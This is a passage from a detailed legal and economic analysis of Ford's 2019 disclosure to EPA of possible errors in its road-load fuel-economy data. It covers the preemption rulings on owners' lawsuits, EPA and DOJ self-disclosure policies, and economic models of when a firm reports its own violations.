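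The judges applied the same reasoning to fraud. EPA has its own powers against a carmaker that deceives it and can choose a response in proportion to the offense, but a jury's verdict could override that choice. The judges also worried that carmakers would send EPA large amounts of paperwork it did not want, for fear that a jury might later find their submissions inadequate.

The owners replied that states may punish deception even where a federal agency also regulates the product. They said Ford had a duty to tell the truth under both state and federal law, and could obey both. They cited *Wyeth v. Levine*, in which the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug maker over a warning label that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. They also argued that Ford had defrauded its customers, not just the agency.

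The Sixth Circuit answered that the drug maker in *Wyeth* could have strengthened its warning without asking anyone, whereas Ford could not change an EPA estimate by itself. The judges held that any fraud on customers was a byproduct of the alleged fraud on EPA. In its advertisements, Ford had used only the EPA figures and had promised nothing about mileage on real roads. Steve Berman, a lawyer for the owners, told Reuters that the ruling was "dead against Supreme Court precedent that gives states the right to regulate deceptive conduct".

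The court's argument is strongest where EPA has exercised judgment. It is less convincing for road load, where the agency usually works from the carmaker's coefficients. If a company had misled EPA about them, EPA's acceptance of the figure would result from the deception and could hardly count as an independent assessment. The judges answer, in effect, that catching the deception is still EPA's job. That is a defensible reading of *Buckman*, but it leaves buyers without a remedy when the agency misses something.

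In a footnote, the judges left open whether owners could sue if EPA itself found that a carmaker had committed fraud. In that case, a jury would not be second-guessing the agency. That possibility did not help these owners, because EPA had closed its review without acting.

### Later limits on the ruling

The legal blog Inside Class Actions predicted that state claims might survive if they paralleled a fraud on an agency but did not depend entirely on it. In August 2024 a different panel of the Sixth Circuit allowed claims of roughly that kind in *Fenner v. General Motors*. Buyers of GM's Duramax diesel pickups complained that GM had advertised the trucks as "clean diesel" although they emitted too much nitrogen oxide.

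*6th Circ. Preemption Ruling Adds Uncertainty For Car Cos* (Savage, Whitfield and Flyer, 2024) describes the five theories in the buyers' case against GM. The court rejected two, that the trucks' emissions exceeded EPA's limits and that they exceeded the levels at which EPA would certify a vehicle, because both challenged EPA's decision. It allowed the other three: that the trucks were dirtier than gasoline trucks, dirtier than a reasonable buyer would expect, and dirtier than GM had advertised. The majority held that a jury could judge those three from evidence unrelated to certification. It treated the GM case as one about fraud on the consumer, unlike the Ford case, which it treated as one about fraud on the regulator.

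One of the three judges, Kethledge (2024), dissented. In *A WLF-Digested Dissenting Opinion*, he objected that no buyer had named any standard of cleanliness except the federal one, and that the majority had limited the Ford ruling "to its facts". His objection has some force. Few people know how much nitrogen oxide a pickup should emit, but anyone can compare a fuel bill with a sticker, so the owners who lost had the more tangible complaint.

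The court returned to the question on June 6, 2025, in *Counts v. General Motors*, a case about diesel Chevrolet Cruzes. The panel included Kethledge and two of the judges who decided the Ford case. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025), the panel vacated a ruling that dismissed the fraud claims as preempted. It told the trial court to decide whether the claims could proceed "without relying in any way on a disagreement with the EPA's determinations".

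Ford's truck owners would probably fail that test too. They complained only that the EPA estimate was wrong, and Ford had advertised only that estimate. The result might be different if a carmaker made its own promise about mileage on the road, or if owners sued over emissions. Savage and colleagues point out that this could become awkward for carbon dioxide, which is closely tied to fuel use, because a claim about inflated mileage would be preempted while one about understated carbon dioxide might go to trial.

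All three authors work at Sidley Austin, the law firm that ran Ford's internal inquiry. Nothing in their article suggests they took part in it, and they write that the opinions are their own. But they argue for uniform federal rules, which carmakers also want, so their criticism of *Fenner* may not be impartial.

### What the lawsuits did to the case for disclosure

The owners' lawyers started from Ford's disclosure. The three complaints quote the company's February statement and securities filings at length, and all include the Ranger, the only truck Ford had named. Without the disclosure, few lawyers would have thought of paying for a coastdown test. Because it reported the concern, Ford faced about four years of litigation over a possible error that no regulator ever confirmed.

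The complaints also contain dates that Ford had not published. The *Dawson* lawyers, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Ford hired Sidley in late October 2018 and began its own investigation in December, after the firm delivered its initial findings. The company, not just a few employees, therefore knew of the concern almost four months before it told EPA. On December 11, during the review, Ford announced that the Ranger was the "most fuel-efficient gas-powered midsize pickup in America". A trial might have examined who approved that claim and what they knew.

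The preemption ruling makes disclosure less risky for a carmaker because it removes much of the private liability that can follow. But it gives the same protection to a carmaker that keeps quiet, so it also makes having a wrong figure less risky. Under the footnote about fraud, a carmaker that reports an honest mistake can expect to stay protected, while one that has cheated risks an EPA finding that might let its customers sue.

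Ford could not count on any of this in February 2019. The Sixth Circuit noted in 2023 that no court had yet decided whether federal law implicitly barred claims of this kind. Ford had some grounds for confidence, because a federal court in New York had held in 2015 that buyers of its Fusion and C-MAX hybrids could not sue over the mere use of EPA estimates. But when Ford went to the regulators, it was still possible that a jury would compare its coastdown tests with the owners'.

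## What US law offers a company that reports its own violation

Ford could read in advance how the government treats companies that report their own violations. Two written policies mattered most in 2019. Under one, EPA offered to reduce or waive civil penalties, and under the other, DOJ offered leniency in deciding whether to bring criminal charges. Both agencies attached conditions, and Ford probably missed EPA's deadline. Both policies were only guidance, so a company could not enforce them in court.

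### EPA's Audit Policy

EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), usually called the Audit Policy, offers lower civil penalties to companies that report their own violations. EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts. One part recovers what the company gained by breaking the law, such as the money it saved on compliance. The other part, which EPA calls "gravity-based", is the punishment. The Audit Policy reduces only the punishment. EPA can still collect the gain, so that violators do not undercut competitors who obeyed the law, but it may waive a trivial gain.

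To escape the punishment entirely, a company has to meet nine conditions:

1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a systematic compliance program.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
4. It came forward before an agency began investigating or was about to find the violation, before anyone sued or complained, and before an employee reported it to the government.
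5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, or told EPA that it needed longer, and remedied any harm.
6. It agreed in writing to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern at several facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
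9. It cooperated with EPA.

A company that fails only the first condition still gets 75% off, so the compliance program accounts for the remaining 25%. A company that fails any other condition gets nothing under the policy, though EPA may give it some credit for good faith under its ordinary penalty rules. Under EPA's definition, a compliance program must include a way for employees to report violations without fear of retaliation, so Speak Up would have counted in Ford's favor. Ford would also have had to show that it assigned responsibility for compliance, monitored its operations and corrected problems promptly. No public information shows how well it did these things for road-load modeling.

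The policy covers violations of every environmental statute that EPA administers, including the Clean Air Act, under which EPA certifies vehicles. Its coverage of fuel economy labels is less certain because they fall under an energy law. A company with a road-load error might therefore get relief for the emissions violation but not for the label.

A carmaker could also have trouble meeting the second condition, because the law requires certification tests, and a violation found through a required test may not count as a voluntary discovery. Ford had a stronger claim because its employees had questioned a calculation through an internal channel, which no certification rule required them to do.

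EPA promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets conditions two through nine, even if it has no systematic program. The promise does not apply if senior managers took part in the violation or deliberately ignored it, or if management generally condoned such conduct. It also does not protect individuals, so an engineer who falsified a coefficient could face charges even if the employer disclosed the violation and avoided them. DOJ makes its own decision and may prosecute a company even when EPA does not recommend it. When EPA opened an online portal for disclosures in 2015, it excluded potential crimes and left them to a separate Voluntary Disclosure Board.

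### Ford and the 21-day deadline

Under EPA's definition, a company has discovered a violation once any officer, director, employee or agent has "an objectively reasonable basis" for believing that one has occurred or may have occurred. The test is whether a prudent person with the same information would have believed this. Discovery can occur before the company finishes investigating. EPA advises a company in doubt to report and let the agency decide.

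Under this definition, the deadline could have been counted from when the employees themselves recognized a possible violation. If they had sound reasons in September 2018 to think that Ford's road loads broke the rules, Ford had until October 22 at the latest to tell EPA. It first contacted the agency on February 18, 2019, 141 to 170 days after the employees' reports, depending on when in September they made them.

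Even counting only from Ford's own investigation in December, Ford missed the deadline, because it took at least 49 days to report. It met the deadline only if nobody at the company had a reasonable basis for suspecting a violation before January 26. That date allows for a weekend and a federal holiday, because EPA moves a deadline that falls on either to the next business day. A government shutdown closed most of EPA from late December to late January, which might excuse about four weeks of the delay but not the months before.

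Ford could best have answered that it had not yet discovered a violation. Its employees had questioned a method, which is not the same as having reason to believe that a particular truck violated the law. EPA (2021) wrote in its FAQ on the policy that the 21 days begin when there is enough information to conclude that "specific violations may have occurred". In February 2019, Ford was still saying that there had been no determination of any effect on its certifications.

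EPA has never required a company to be certain of a violation before reporting it. EPA took that position in its *Audit Policy Interpretive Guidance* (1997), which was still in force when Ford came forward, and a company can report a violation without admitting to it. Whether Ford reported in time therefore depends on what its employees had seen. A coastdown test that plainly contradicted the model would probably have started the reporting period, while a hunch that somebody had used old tire data would not. The employees' reports are not public, so outsiders can say only that Ford was probably late if there was a violation. If there was none, Ford had no penalty to reduce.

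EPA may accept a late disclosure in exceptional cases, including those too complex for a company to identify the violation within 21 days. A review of road-load models might qualify. But no known source shows that Ford asked for relief under the Audit Policy, and its February statement and securities filings do not mention the policy. EPA publishes the settlements it reaches under the policy, but a case that ends without a penalty produces no settlement.

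Disclosing a violation to the federal government also does not resolve state claims. EPA advises companies that want to resolve those claims to report to the state as well, so Ford had a practical reason to tell CARB even after EPA knew.

### What a late report is worth

EPA's ordinary penalty rules apply to a company that misses the deadline. For vehicles, these rules are now in EPA's *Clean Air Act Title II Vehicle & Engine Civil Penalty Policy* (2021), which replaced a 2009 policy. EPA applied the new rules to pending cases in which it had not yet proposed a penalty. Its review of Ford was still open in January 2021, so the new rules would probably have governed any administrative penalty.

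These rules are much less generous. A company that settles before EPA files a complaint can get up to 20% off the punishment for cooperating, and self-reporting is only one form of cooperation. Fixing the affected vehicles can reduce the amount at an earlier stage of the calculation by up to 30%. Liability is strict, so an honest mistake is still a violation, and EPA never reduces a penalty because a company did not know the law.

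The difference is large for a company of Ford's size. One step in EPA's calculation raises the punishment by 0.15% of the violator's annual revenue. Ford took in about $127 billion in 2020, so this step alone would add about $190 million. The full cooperation discount would take off $38 million of that, and the Audit Policy would take off at least $143 million. These figures are rough, because EPA's staff may reduce the increase for size when it makes up most of the penalty. A case that large would also probably go to court, where these rules do not control what the government seeks.

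### What prosecutors offered in 2019 and what they offer now

The Department of Justice's 1991 guidance on environmental crimes, *Factors In Decisions On Criminal Prosecutions*, was still in force when Ford came forward. In it, prosecutors said they would treat voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor, along with cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance program. They set no deadline in days and guaranteed no outcome.

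The guidance relies largely on examples of hypothetical companies. Company A trains its employees, runs a hotline for suspected violations and audits itself regularly. When an audit shows that employees have been dumping hazardous waste, the company reports the dumping as soon as it is confirmed, cleans up, disciplines those responsible and gives the government their names. Company A has a good chance of escaping prosecution altogether. Company D also finds violations but corrects them quietly, and the government learns of them months or years later. Company D's chances are much worse, partly because regulators had relied on its false reports and tightened the limits on other firms.

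Like Company A, Ford had a reporting channel and went to the authorities itself. Unlike Company A, it went before it had confirmed anything, which should count in its favor, but it also took months to do so, which should not help it. Prosecutors also wanted the "complete results of any internal or external investigation", which was awkward for Ford because attorney-client privilege may have protected Sidley Austin's findings. What Ford handed over is not publicly known.

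DOJ's decision to close the case does not show that Ford benefited from its disclosure. Under the 1991 guidance, prosecutors consider leniency only when the law and the evidence would otherwise support a prosecution, so leniency would not have been a factor if they found no crime.

DOJ has since made its offer more definite. In the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2023), the Environmental Crimes Section promised not to seek a guilty plea from a company that disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and repaired the damage, unless there were aggravating factors such as a serious threat to public health or concealment by senior management. In return, the company had to report directly to prosecutors. Telling a regulator was no longer enough, though a report to DOJ within seven days of one to a regulator counted as simultaneous. The section wanted to stop companies from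 choosing whichever agency looked most lenient. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2024) kept these terms and added detail on mergers and on the harm delay can do.

Ford might not have met that requirement. It told EPA on February 18, 2019, and would have had to tell DOJ by February 25. Ford does not say in its filings whether it did.

The next change began elsewhere in the Department of Justice (DOJ), which revised its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* in May 2025. Under that policy, the division will decline to prosecute a company that discloses the misconduct, cooperates and remedies it, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. It must also share the facts it has learned, but it does not have to waive attorney-client privilege.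 On March 10, 2026, DOJ extended this approach to all corporate crime except antitrust, replacing the separate environmental policy.

| | 1991 guidance (in force in 2019) | 2023 environmental policy | 2026 department-wide policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the report | The appropriate government agency | DOJ, at most seven days after a regulator | DOJ, with exceptions for some good-faith reports to regulators |
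| Best result for the company | A good chance of no prosecution | No guilty plea | No prosecution |
| If aggravating factors are present | Prosecutors weigh all the factors | Possibly fewer charges or a lower fine | Usually an agreement not to prosecute, with conditions |

The value of the exception for reports made to regulators remains unclear. *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity* quotes DOJ's warning that such reports "generally do not qualify". Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* calls the exception potentially valuable for companies that do not at first see any criminal liability. Ford was in roughly that position in February 2019, at least by its own account.

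Under the 2025 version of the policy, a company can still qualify after a whistleblower has gone to DOJ, as long as it reports within 120 days of receiving that person's internal complaint. Beveridge & Diamond report that the new policy applies this limit throughout the department. If one of Ford's employees had also contacted prosecutors, the 120 days would have run out by January 28, 2019, three weeks before Ford called EPA.

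Environmental lawyers do not yet know how generous the new policy will be in practice. It sets discounts as percentages of the fines in the federal sentencing guidelines, but those fine provisions do not cover environmental crimes, according to National Law Review's *Navigating DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement Landscape* (2026). The article adds that the environmental prosecutors had previously "flatly refused" to sign non-prosecution agreements over environmental violations.

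DOJ now publishes every decision under the policy not to prosecute a company. A case like Ford's might therefore leave a fuller public record today, but only if prosecutors believed a crime had occurred. They can still close a case for lack of evidence without publicly explaining why.

### How voluntary a disclosure is

Besides hoping for leniency, a company may report its own violation because the law requires it to, because it owes its investors the information, or because it fears that an employee will report first.

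According to the rules reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), carmakers must report an emission-related defect to EPA within 15 working days of determining that it exists in at least 25 vehicles of the same model year. This duty lasts for five years after the end of the model year. The rule fits Ford's problem poorly because it concerns faults in a vehicle's design, materials or workmanship, such as a catalytic converter that fails early. A truck with a miscalculated road load may have been built exactly as Ford intended, with the mistake only in the paperwork.

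When the law does require a company to report a violation, the two agencies treat the report differently. DOJ does not consider a required disclosure voluntary. EPA asks only whether the company discovered the violation voluntarily, so a required report can still earn a penalty reduction under the Audit Policy. A carmaker that reports a defect on time could therefore qualify for leniency from EPA but not from DOJ.

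Securities law probably put more pressure on Ford. Its annual report for 2018 is dated February 21, 2019, the day it announced the matter. An annual report must cover material risks and may not mislead investors by omitting important facts, although US law does not require a company to reveal all bad news immediately. The chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify the report. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it could cost, a test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* in 1988. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, even a small chance of a serious emissions case could pass that test.

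The filing was due by March 1, so Ford could have delayed the decision by only another week. It told EPA on Monday and investors on Thursday, as one would expect of a company that wanted its regulator to know first. The timing does not prove that the filing prompted the disclosure. Ford had left the matter out of its October 2018 quarterly report, which it issued after the employees' complaints. By February it had a law firm's initial findings and an investigation of its own, which made silence harder to defend.

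Employees can also report violations to the government, which in some fields pays them for it. A 2015 law lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, give whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. In November 2021 the agency made its first award, more than $24 million, to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. He received the maximum 30% of the $81 million the two companies paid in cash.

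Ford's employees could not have expected such a reward. The 2015 law covers violations that create a risk of death or serious injury, and an error in a fuel economy test doesn't create one. Nobody had yet received an award when the employees made their reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, did pay for tips about securities fraud. An employee who knew of the problem could have reported it to the commission if Ford had misled its investors, so the annual report made such a tip a greater threat.

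Ford would have lost its claim to leniency under the Audit Policy if someone had tipped off the government before the company disclosed the problem. From September 2018, at least a handful of people at Ford could have done so.

### The stakes since 2025

A carmaker that uses the wrong road load has less at stake than Ford did in 2019, because the federal government has since abolished the greenhouse gas limits and the fines for missing the fuel economy standard.

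A carmaker whose fleet missed the fuel economy standard used to pay a fine for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short, multiplied by the number of vehicles in the fleet. At $14 per tenth, the rate that eventually applied to 2019 models, a shortfall of half a mile per gallon across a million trucks would cost $70 million, unless the company had credits to cover it. In July 2025 Congress set the fine to zero in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law, though the standards remain in force.

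The government has also been revising the standards. In December 2025 the Department of Transportation proposed lowering the fleet average for 2031 to about 34.5 mpg, from about 50 mpg under the previous rules, and a new fuel economy rule followed on September 25, 2026. Because the fine is zero, the level of the standard has little effect on what an error would cost a carmaker.

In February 2026, EPA repealed the greenhouse gas limits, removing another reason to want a low road load. Under those limits, a company whose vehicles tested better than required earned credits, which it could keep for later years or sell to competitors. An understated road load would have given the company credits it had not earned.

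Most of the law on false test data remains in force. Carmakers still have to certify each model for traditional pollutants, label its fuel economy and supply the road load for the tests. EPA can void certificates and seek civil penalties of tens of thousands of dollars for each vehicle sold without a valid one. It still offered penalty reductions under the Audit Policy in 2026.

The criminal law has not changed either. EPA notes in its penalty policy that knowing violations can be prosecuted under the general federal false statements statute, which carries up to five years in prison, or under the Clean Air Act, which carries up to two years for a false statement. A carmaker that knowingly submits a false road load therefore risks the same charges as in 2019, although it now has less to gain by doing so.

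## Economic models of when a firm reports itself, applied to Ford

### Why a lower fine need not weaken deterrence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a government can lower the fine for companies that report themselves without weakening their incentive to obey the law. A company considering a violation cares about the expected fine, which is the full fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a company that reports itself pays exactly that amount, it has the same reason to obey the law as before.

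Suppose the full fine is $100 million and the regulator catches one violator in five. The expected fine is $20 million, so a company that would gain $15 million from a violation obeys the law, and one that would gain $25 million breaks it. If the regulator also accepts $20 million from any company that reports itself, both companies make the same choices. Ten violators pay $200 million in total whether two are caught or all ten report, but the regulator doesn't have to track down the ones that report. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they replace a one-in-five chance of a $100 million fine with a certain fine of $20 million.

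The savings from self-reporting are smaller than they appear, because companies will pay the $20 million only while they believe the regulator would catch one in five violators that don't report themselves. The regulator therefore has to keep its inspectors and laboratory ready, which Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, compare to maintaining an army in peacetime. For road load, the threat of being caught was already weak, because EPA's confirmatory tests normally use the carmaker's own coefficients.

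Early reporting is also valuable in itself when a violation keeps causing harm. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, pointed out that a company that keeps quiet cleans up only if the government catches it, whereas one that reports always cleans up as much as is worthwhile. A carmaker with a wrong road load does more harm with every truck it sells. At 5,000 trucks a month, two years of silence would put 120,000 trucks with wrong labels on the road. Innes added that the government can raise the fine for silent companies at no cost and then inspect less. In the example above, a fine of $200 million and a one-in-ten chance of detection would deter just as well.

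These results depend on the size of the discount. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that breaks the law because doing so is profitable even after the fine. In each period the company decides how much harm to do and whether to report what it has done so far. A lower fine for self-reporting makes it report sooner, which limits the harm, but also makes each period of misconduct more profitable, so the company does more of it. In the paper's numerical example, the full fine takes two-thirds of the illegal profit and the government has a 40% chance of detecting the misconduct in each period. A 50% discount then raises total harm by about 17%, and a 90% discount raises it by 47%. If the full fine takes only one-sixth of the profit, a 90% discount reduces harm by about 1.5%.

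Under the 50% discount, the company in this example passes up its first opportunity to report, risks one more period of silence, and then comes forward. For misconduct that can happen only once, Admati and colleagues prove that a discount never reduces harm, because a company accepts the discount only when doing so lowers the expected cost of the violation. They acknowledge Kaplow and Shavell's point that self-reporting saves enforcement costs, which their model leaves out, but argue that a regulator has to weigh those savings against the extra harm.

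The argument applies to Ford only if someone there understated road loads on purpose. Reducing penalties for firms that report themselves cannot cause an honest mistake, although it might make a company less careful about checking for one.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, companies know what they have done, but a carmaker may not know that its road loads are wrong until it pays for coastdown tests, which can then become evidence against it. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that holding a company liable for everything its employees do can discourage it from monitoring them, because monitoring can produce such evidence.

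Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate this with a firm whose employees may break the law. If the firm does not monitor them, five do so, and the government detects each violation with a probability of 1/5. If the firm does monitor them, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. With a fine of F per violation, the firm expects to pay

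- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring.

Monitoring prevents two violations and still leaves the firm worse off. Raising the fine doesn't help, because it widens the gap.

The probability rises because a company has trouble keeping what it learns secret. Prosecutors can subpoena its records, and under US law a company cannot refuse on the grounds that they incriminate it. Employees may also talk, sometimes for a reward. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high fine that the government reduces, but does not waive, for firms that monitor, investigate and report. EPA's Audit Policy resembles this, though a company that qualifies pays back only what it gained, which may be much less than the harm it did.

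Pfaff and Sanchirico applied the same idea to companies that do not know whether they comply. Their example is the Coors Brewing Company, which carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review.

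They also found a less obvious problem, which is that fines can discourage a company from investigating itself. In one of their examples, the regulator has a 30% chance of catching a company that has investigated itself and a 15% chance of catching one that has not. Suppose, with round sums added for illustration, that a hidden violation does $60 million of harm and would cost $40 million to fix. The regulator sets the fine at $200 million, so that a company that has investigated expects to pay $60 million, the full harm, if it leaves the problem alone. It will therefore spend the $40 million on the repair. But a company that has not investigated expects to pay only $30 million in fines, which is less than the repair it would make if it knew about the problem, so it is better off not investigating.

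A discount for disclosure can correct this. Suppose the regulator charges $60 million for a violation that a company discloses and $400 million for one that the regulator discovers itself. A company that does not look now expects to pay $60 million, and one that looks and keeps quiet expects to pay $120 million. Looking and fixing costs $40 million plus the cost of the investigation, so the company will look as long as the investigation costs less than $20 million, which is also the most that an investigation would be worth to society.

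This solution works only if the regulator can verify what a company discloses. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies might report minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones. As an alternative, they suggest basing the fine on how the regulator discovered the violation, since an incriminating internal document is a sign that the company investigated. In their example, the regulator finds such documents in 70% of the cases where it catches a company that investigated, but in only 20% of the cases where it catches one that did not. The regulator has to charge one and one-third times the harm when it finds a document and eight times the harm when it does not, so that both kinds of company expect a fine equal to the harm. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, which does not produce the result it states.) They also propose an extra fine for violations that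 a company would have fixed if it had looked, which would punish ignorance directly.

Once employees had raised concerns through Speak Up, Ford could no longer avoid knowing about them, but it could still decide how thoroughly to investigate. Every outside lawyer, expert and laboratory it brought in increased the number of people and documents that might reveal a problem, and attorney-client privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A company that meant to keep the matter secret would therefore have had good reason to investigate less.

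### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of what Ford faced. A company has found an error in its certification data. If the government discovers the error first, the company pays the full fine of $100 million. If the company reports it, the fine is $20 million. Private lawsuits cost the company another $30 million if the error becomes public, no matter who reveals it.

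Reporting therefore costs $50 million. Silence costs nothing if the secret holds and $130 million if it does not, so its expected cost is p × $130 million, where p is the chance of detection. Reporting is cheaper when

p × 130 > 50, or p > 0.38.

| Chance of detection (p) | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $13 million | $50 million | Silence |
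| 0.38 | $50 million | $50 million | Equal |
| 0.6 | $78 million | $50 million | Reporting |

Employees who know of the problem can move a company from the top row to the bottom one. Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of finding the error by itself, and five employees who know about it each have a 15% chance of telling someone outside the company. The error stays hidden only if the regulator misses it and all five keep quiet. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.85⁵, or about 0.4, so the chance of detection is about 0.6. Three such employees would be enough to make reporting cheaper, and Ford's "handful" was probably at least that many. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but colleagues who share a worry may not.

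An internal channel such as Speak Up affects a firm's decision to report itself by putting employees' concerns on record, which makes it harder for managers to deny later that they knew. It also gives the company a chance to report first, since employees who are worried about a calculation may go to the government if nobody inside will listen.

The lawsuits matter as much as the fine. Without them, reporting would pay once the probability of detection, p, exceeded 0.2, as in the example for Kaplow and Shavell. With them, a company facing a 10% chance of detection would stay silent even if the government waived its fine, because reporting would still cost $30 million in lawsuits, while silence would have an expected cost of $13 million. In the example, the Sixth Circuit's preemption ruling moves the threshold back toward 0.2.

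Ford differed from this company in one important respect, because it had not established that there was an error. Let s be the chance that the concern is justified. If it is not, the government imposes no fine, but the lawsuits still follow, as they did for Ford. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, become

- reporting: 30 + 20s
- silence: p × (30 + 100s).

With p at 0.6 and s at 0.5, reporting costs $40 million and staying silent costs $48 million. If s is only 0.2, reporting costs $34 million and staying silent costs $30 million. So a company that is fairly sure of its innocence has less reason to report, at least if fines and lawsuits are the only costs.

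### What outsiders infer from silence

The models so far assume that investors and customers learn nothing until somebody reveals the error. But they might also draw conclusions from a company's silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained how, using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can say nothing or make a vague statement, but is not allowed to lie.

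A seller whose box holds 100 apples would say so to get the best price, so buyers conclude that a silent seller has at most 99. A seller with 99 would then speak up too, to avoid being taken for someone with fewer, and the same reasoning continues down to zero. Buyers therefore take silence as a sign that the box is empty, and conclude that a seller who claims "at least six" apples has exactly six. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concluded that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable.

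This reasoning doesn't hold for carmakers because it requires buyers to know that the seller is informed. If it did hold, Ford would have gained little by hiding its concern. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, dropped that requirement in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). When some sellers have never counted their apples, a silent seller may not know the number, so buyers can't tell which silent sellers are hiding bad news.

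The effect is large. Suppose half the sellers have counted their apples and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Buyers will then pay a silent seller for about 41 apples, so sellers who know they have fewer will keep quiet. If only one seller in a hundred has counted, buyers will pay a silent seller for almost the average of 50 apples, and a seller with an empty box loses nothing by keeping quiet.

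Ford was close to that last case before February 2019. Most carmakers have no internal dispute about road load at any given time, so investors had no reason to take Ford's silence as a sign of a problem. News of an inquiry, even without any findings, would have given them a reason, because they would have known that Ford had something to disclose.

The same reasoning applies to the coastdown test results that Ford later withheld. Ford had announced that it was hiring a laboratory to run the tests, so outsiders could expect it to have results. Buyers in Grossman's model would infer from Ford's silence that the results were bad. That inference would be too harsh, because sellers in the model lose nothing by disclosing, while Ford was defending itself in court until 2023. Lawyers may advise a defendant to publish nothing, even if the data are favorable.

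### Possible reasons for Ford's decision

The public record is not enough to establish why Ford reported itself. Ford had several reasons to do so, and the executives who made the decision may have had different motives. Still, some explanations fit the record better than others, and internal documents could confirm or rule out several of them.

**Fear of a leak** is the natural explanation given the worked example. Several employees knew of the concern, Ford stood to lose any claim to leniency under the Audit Policy if one of them went to the government first, and it contacted EPA before it had the laboratory's results. But a company that feared a leak in September would hardly have waited until February, and there is no sign that any employee threatened to go outside the company. The fear may have grown as more people, including lawyers and experts, joined the inquiry. Evidence that Ford's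 lawyers warned of a leak, or that an employee had contacted an agency, would support this explanation.

Ford's duties under securities law best explain the timing, since its annual report came out on the day of the announcement. But securities law would have required disclosure only to investors, and Ford went to EPA first. It also told the public much more in its press statement than in the annual report. If Ford disclosed because of the filing, there should be drafts and minutes from January or February showing that lawyers or auditors insisted on including the matter. The filing affected at most the date of the announcement if Ford had decided to approach EPA before anyone began drafting the report.

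Jessica Caldwell, an analyst at Edmunds, told Transport Topics that everyone treated emissions testing "very delicately because of what happened at VW". In terms of the example, the Volkswagen scandal raised the fine a company could expect if the government caught it hiding something. Ford clearly had Volkswagen in mind, because it ruled out defeat devices in its first statement. But the scandal had been public since 2015 and affected every carmaker, so it cannot explain why Ford reported in February 2019 or establish whether a competitor would have done the same. Researchers would need to know how carmakers handled similar internal concerns before and after 2015, including concerns they never reported.

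**Ford's earlier label corrections.** Ford corrected fuel economy labels in 2014 and paid owners as much as $1,050 each. Managers who remembered this knew that the company could survive another correction, and that regulators would be less patient if they caught it with wrong figures again. Both were reasons to report a new problem. But another correction would also make Ford look careless, which was a reason to hide it. Neither Ford's statement nor its securities filings on the matter mention 2014. Only the documents managers had when they decided could show whether the earlier corrections influenced them, and in which direction.

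**Standing with regulators.** Ford needs EPA's approval for new models every year, so losing the agency's trust could hurt it more than a fine. Ford told EPA before the public, which fits this explanation. It contacted CARB later, which fits less well because Ford needed California's approval too. If Ford was trying to protect a working relationship, it was mainly the one with EPA. Notes from the February 19 briefing might show what Ford hoped for. EPA's testing records could show whether the agency then checked Ford's vehicles more or less often than other carmakers' vehicles.

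**Confidence that it would be cleared.** The investigations ended without action, but that is weak evidence of what Ford expected in February 2019. Kim Pittel told reporters at the time that it was too early to say whether there was a problem with the labels. Confidence alone is a weak reason to report, as the worked example shows, because a company that expects to be cleared has less to fear from a leak. It makes more sense combined with another reason, such as the annual report. If Ford had to say something anyway, confidence would have made it easier to invite the regulators in. The findings that Sidley Austin delivered in December 2018, and any coastdown tests from before February 18, would show how much reason Ford had to be confident.

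**Integrity.** In its statement, Ford said that it earned trust in its brand "by acting with integrity and transparency". Some of its conduct supports this. Managers responded to the employees' concern by bringing in outsiders, and the company named a new and important truck before it knew whether anything was wrong with it. But Ford also advertised the Ranger's fuel economy in December 2018 while its review was under way, took months to tell the regulators and never published its test results. Pittel described the months before the announcement as "a long and deep discovery process", which could mean that Ford was thorough or that it was slow to come forward.

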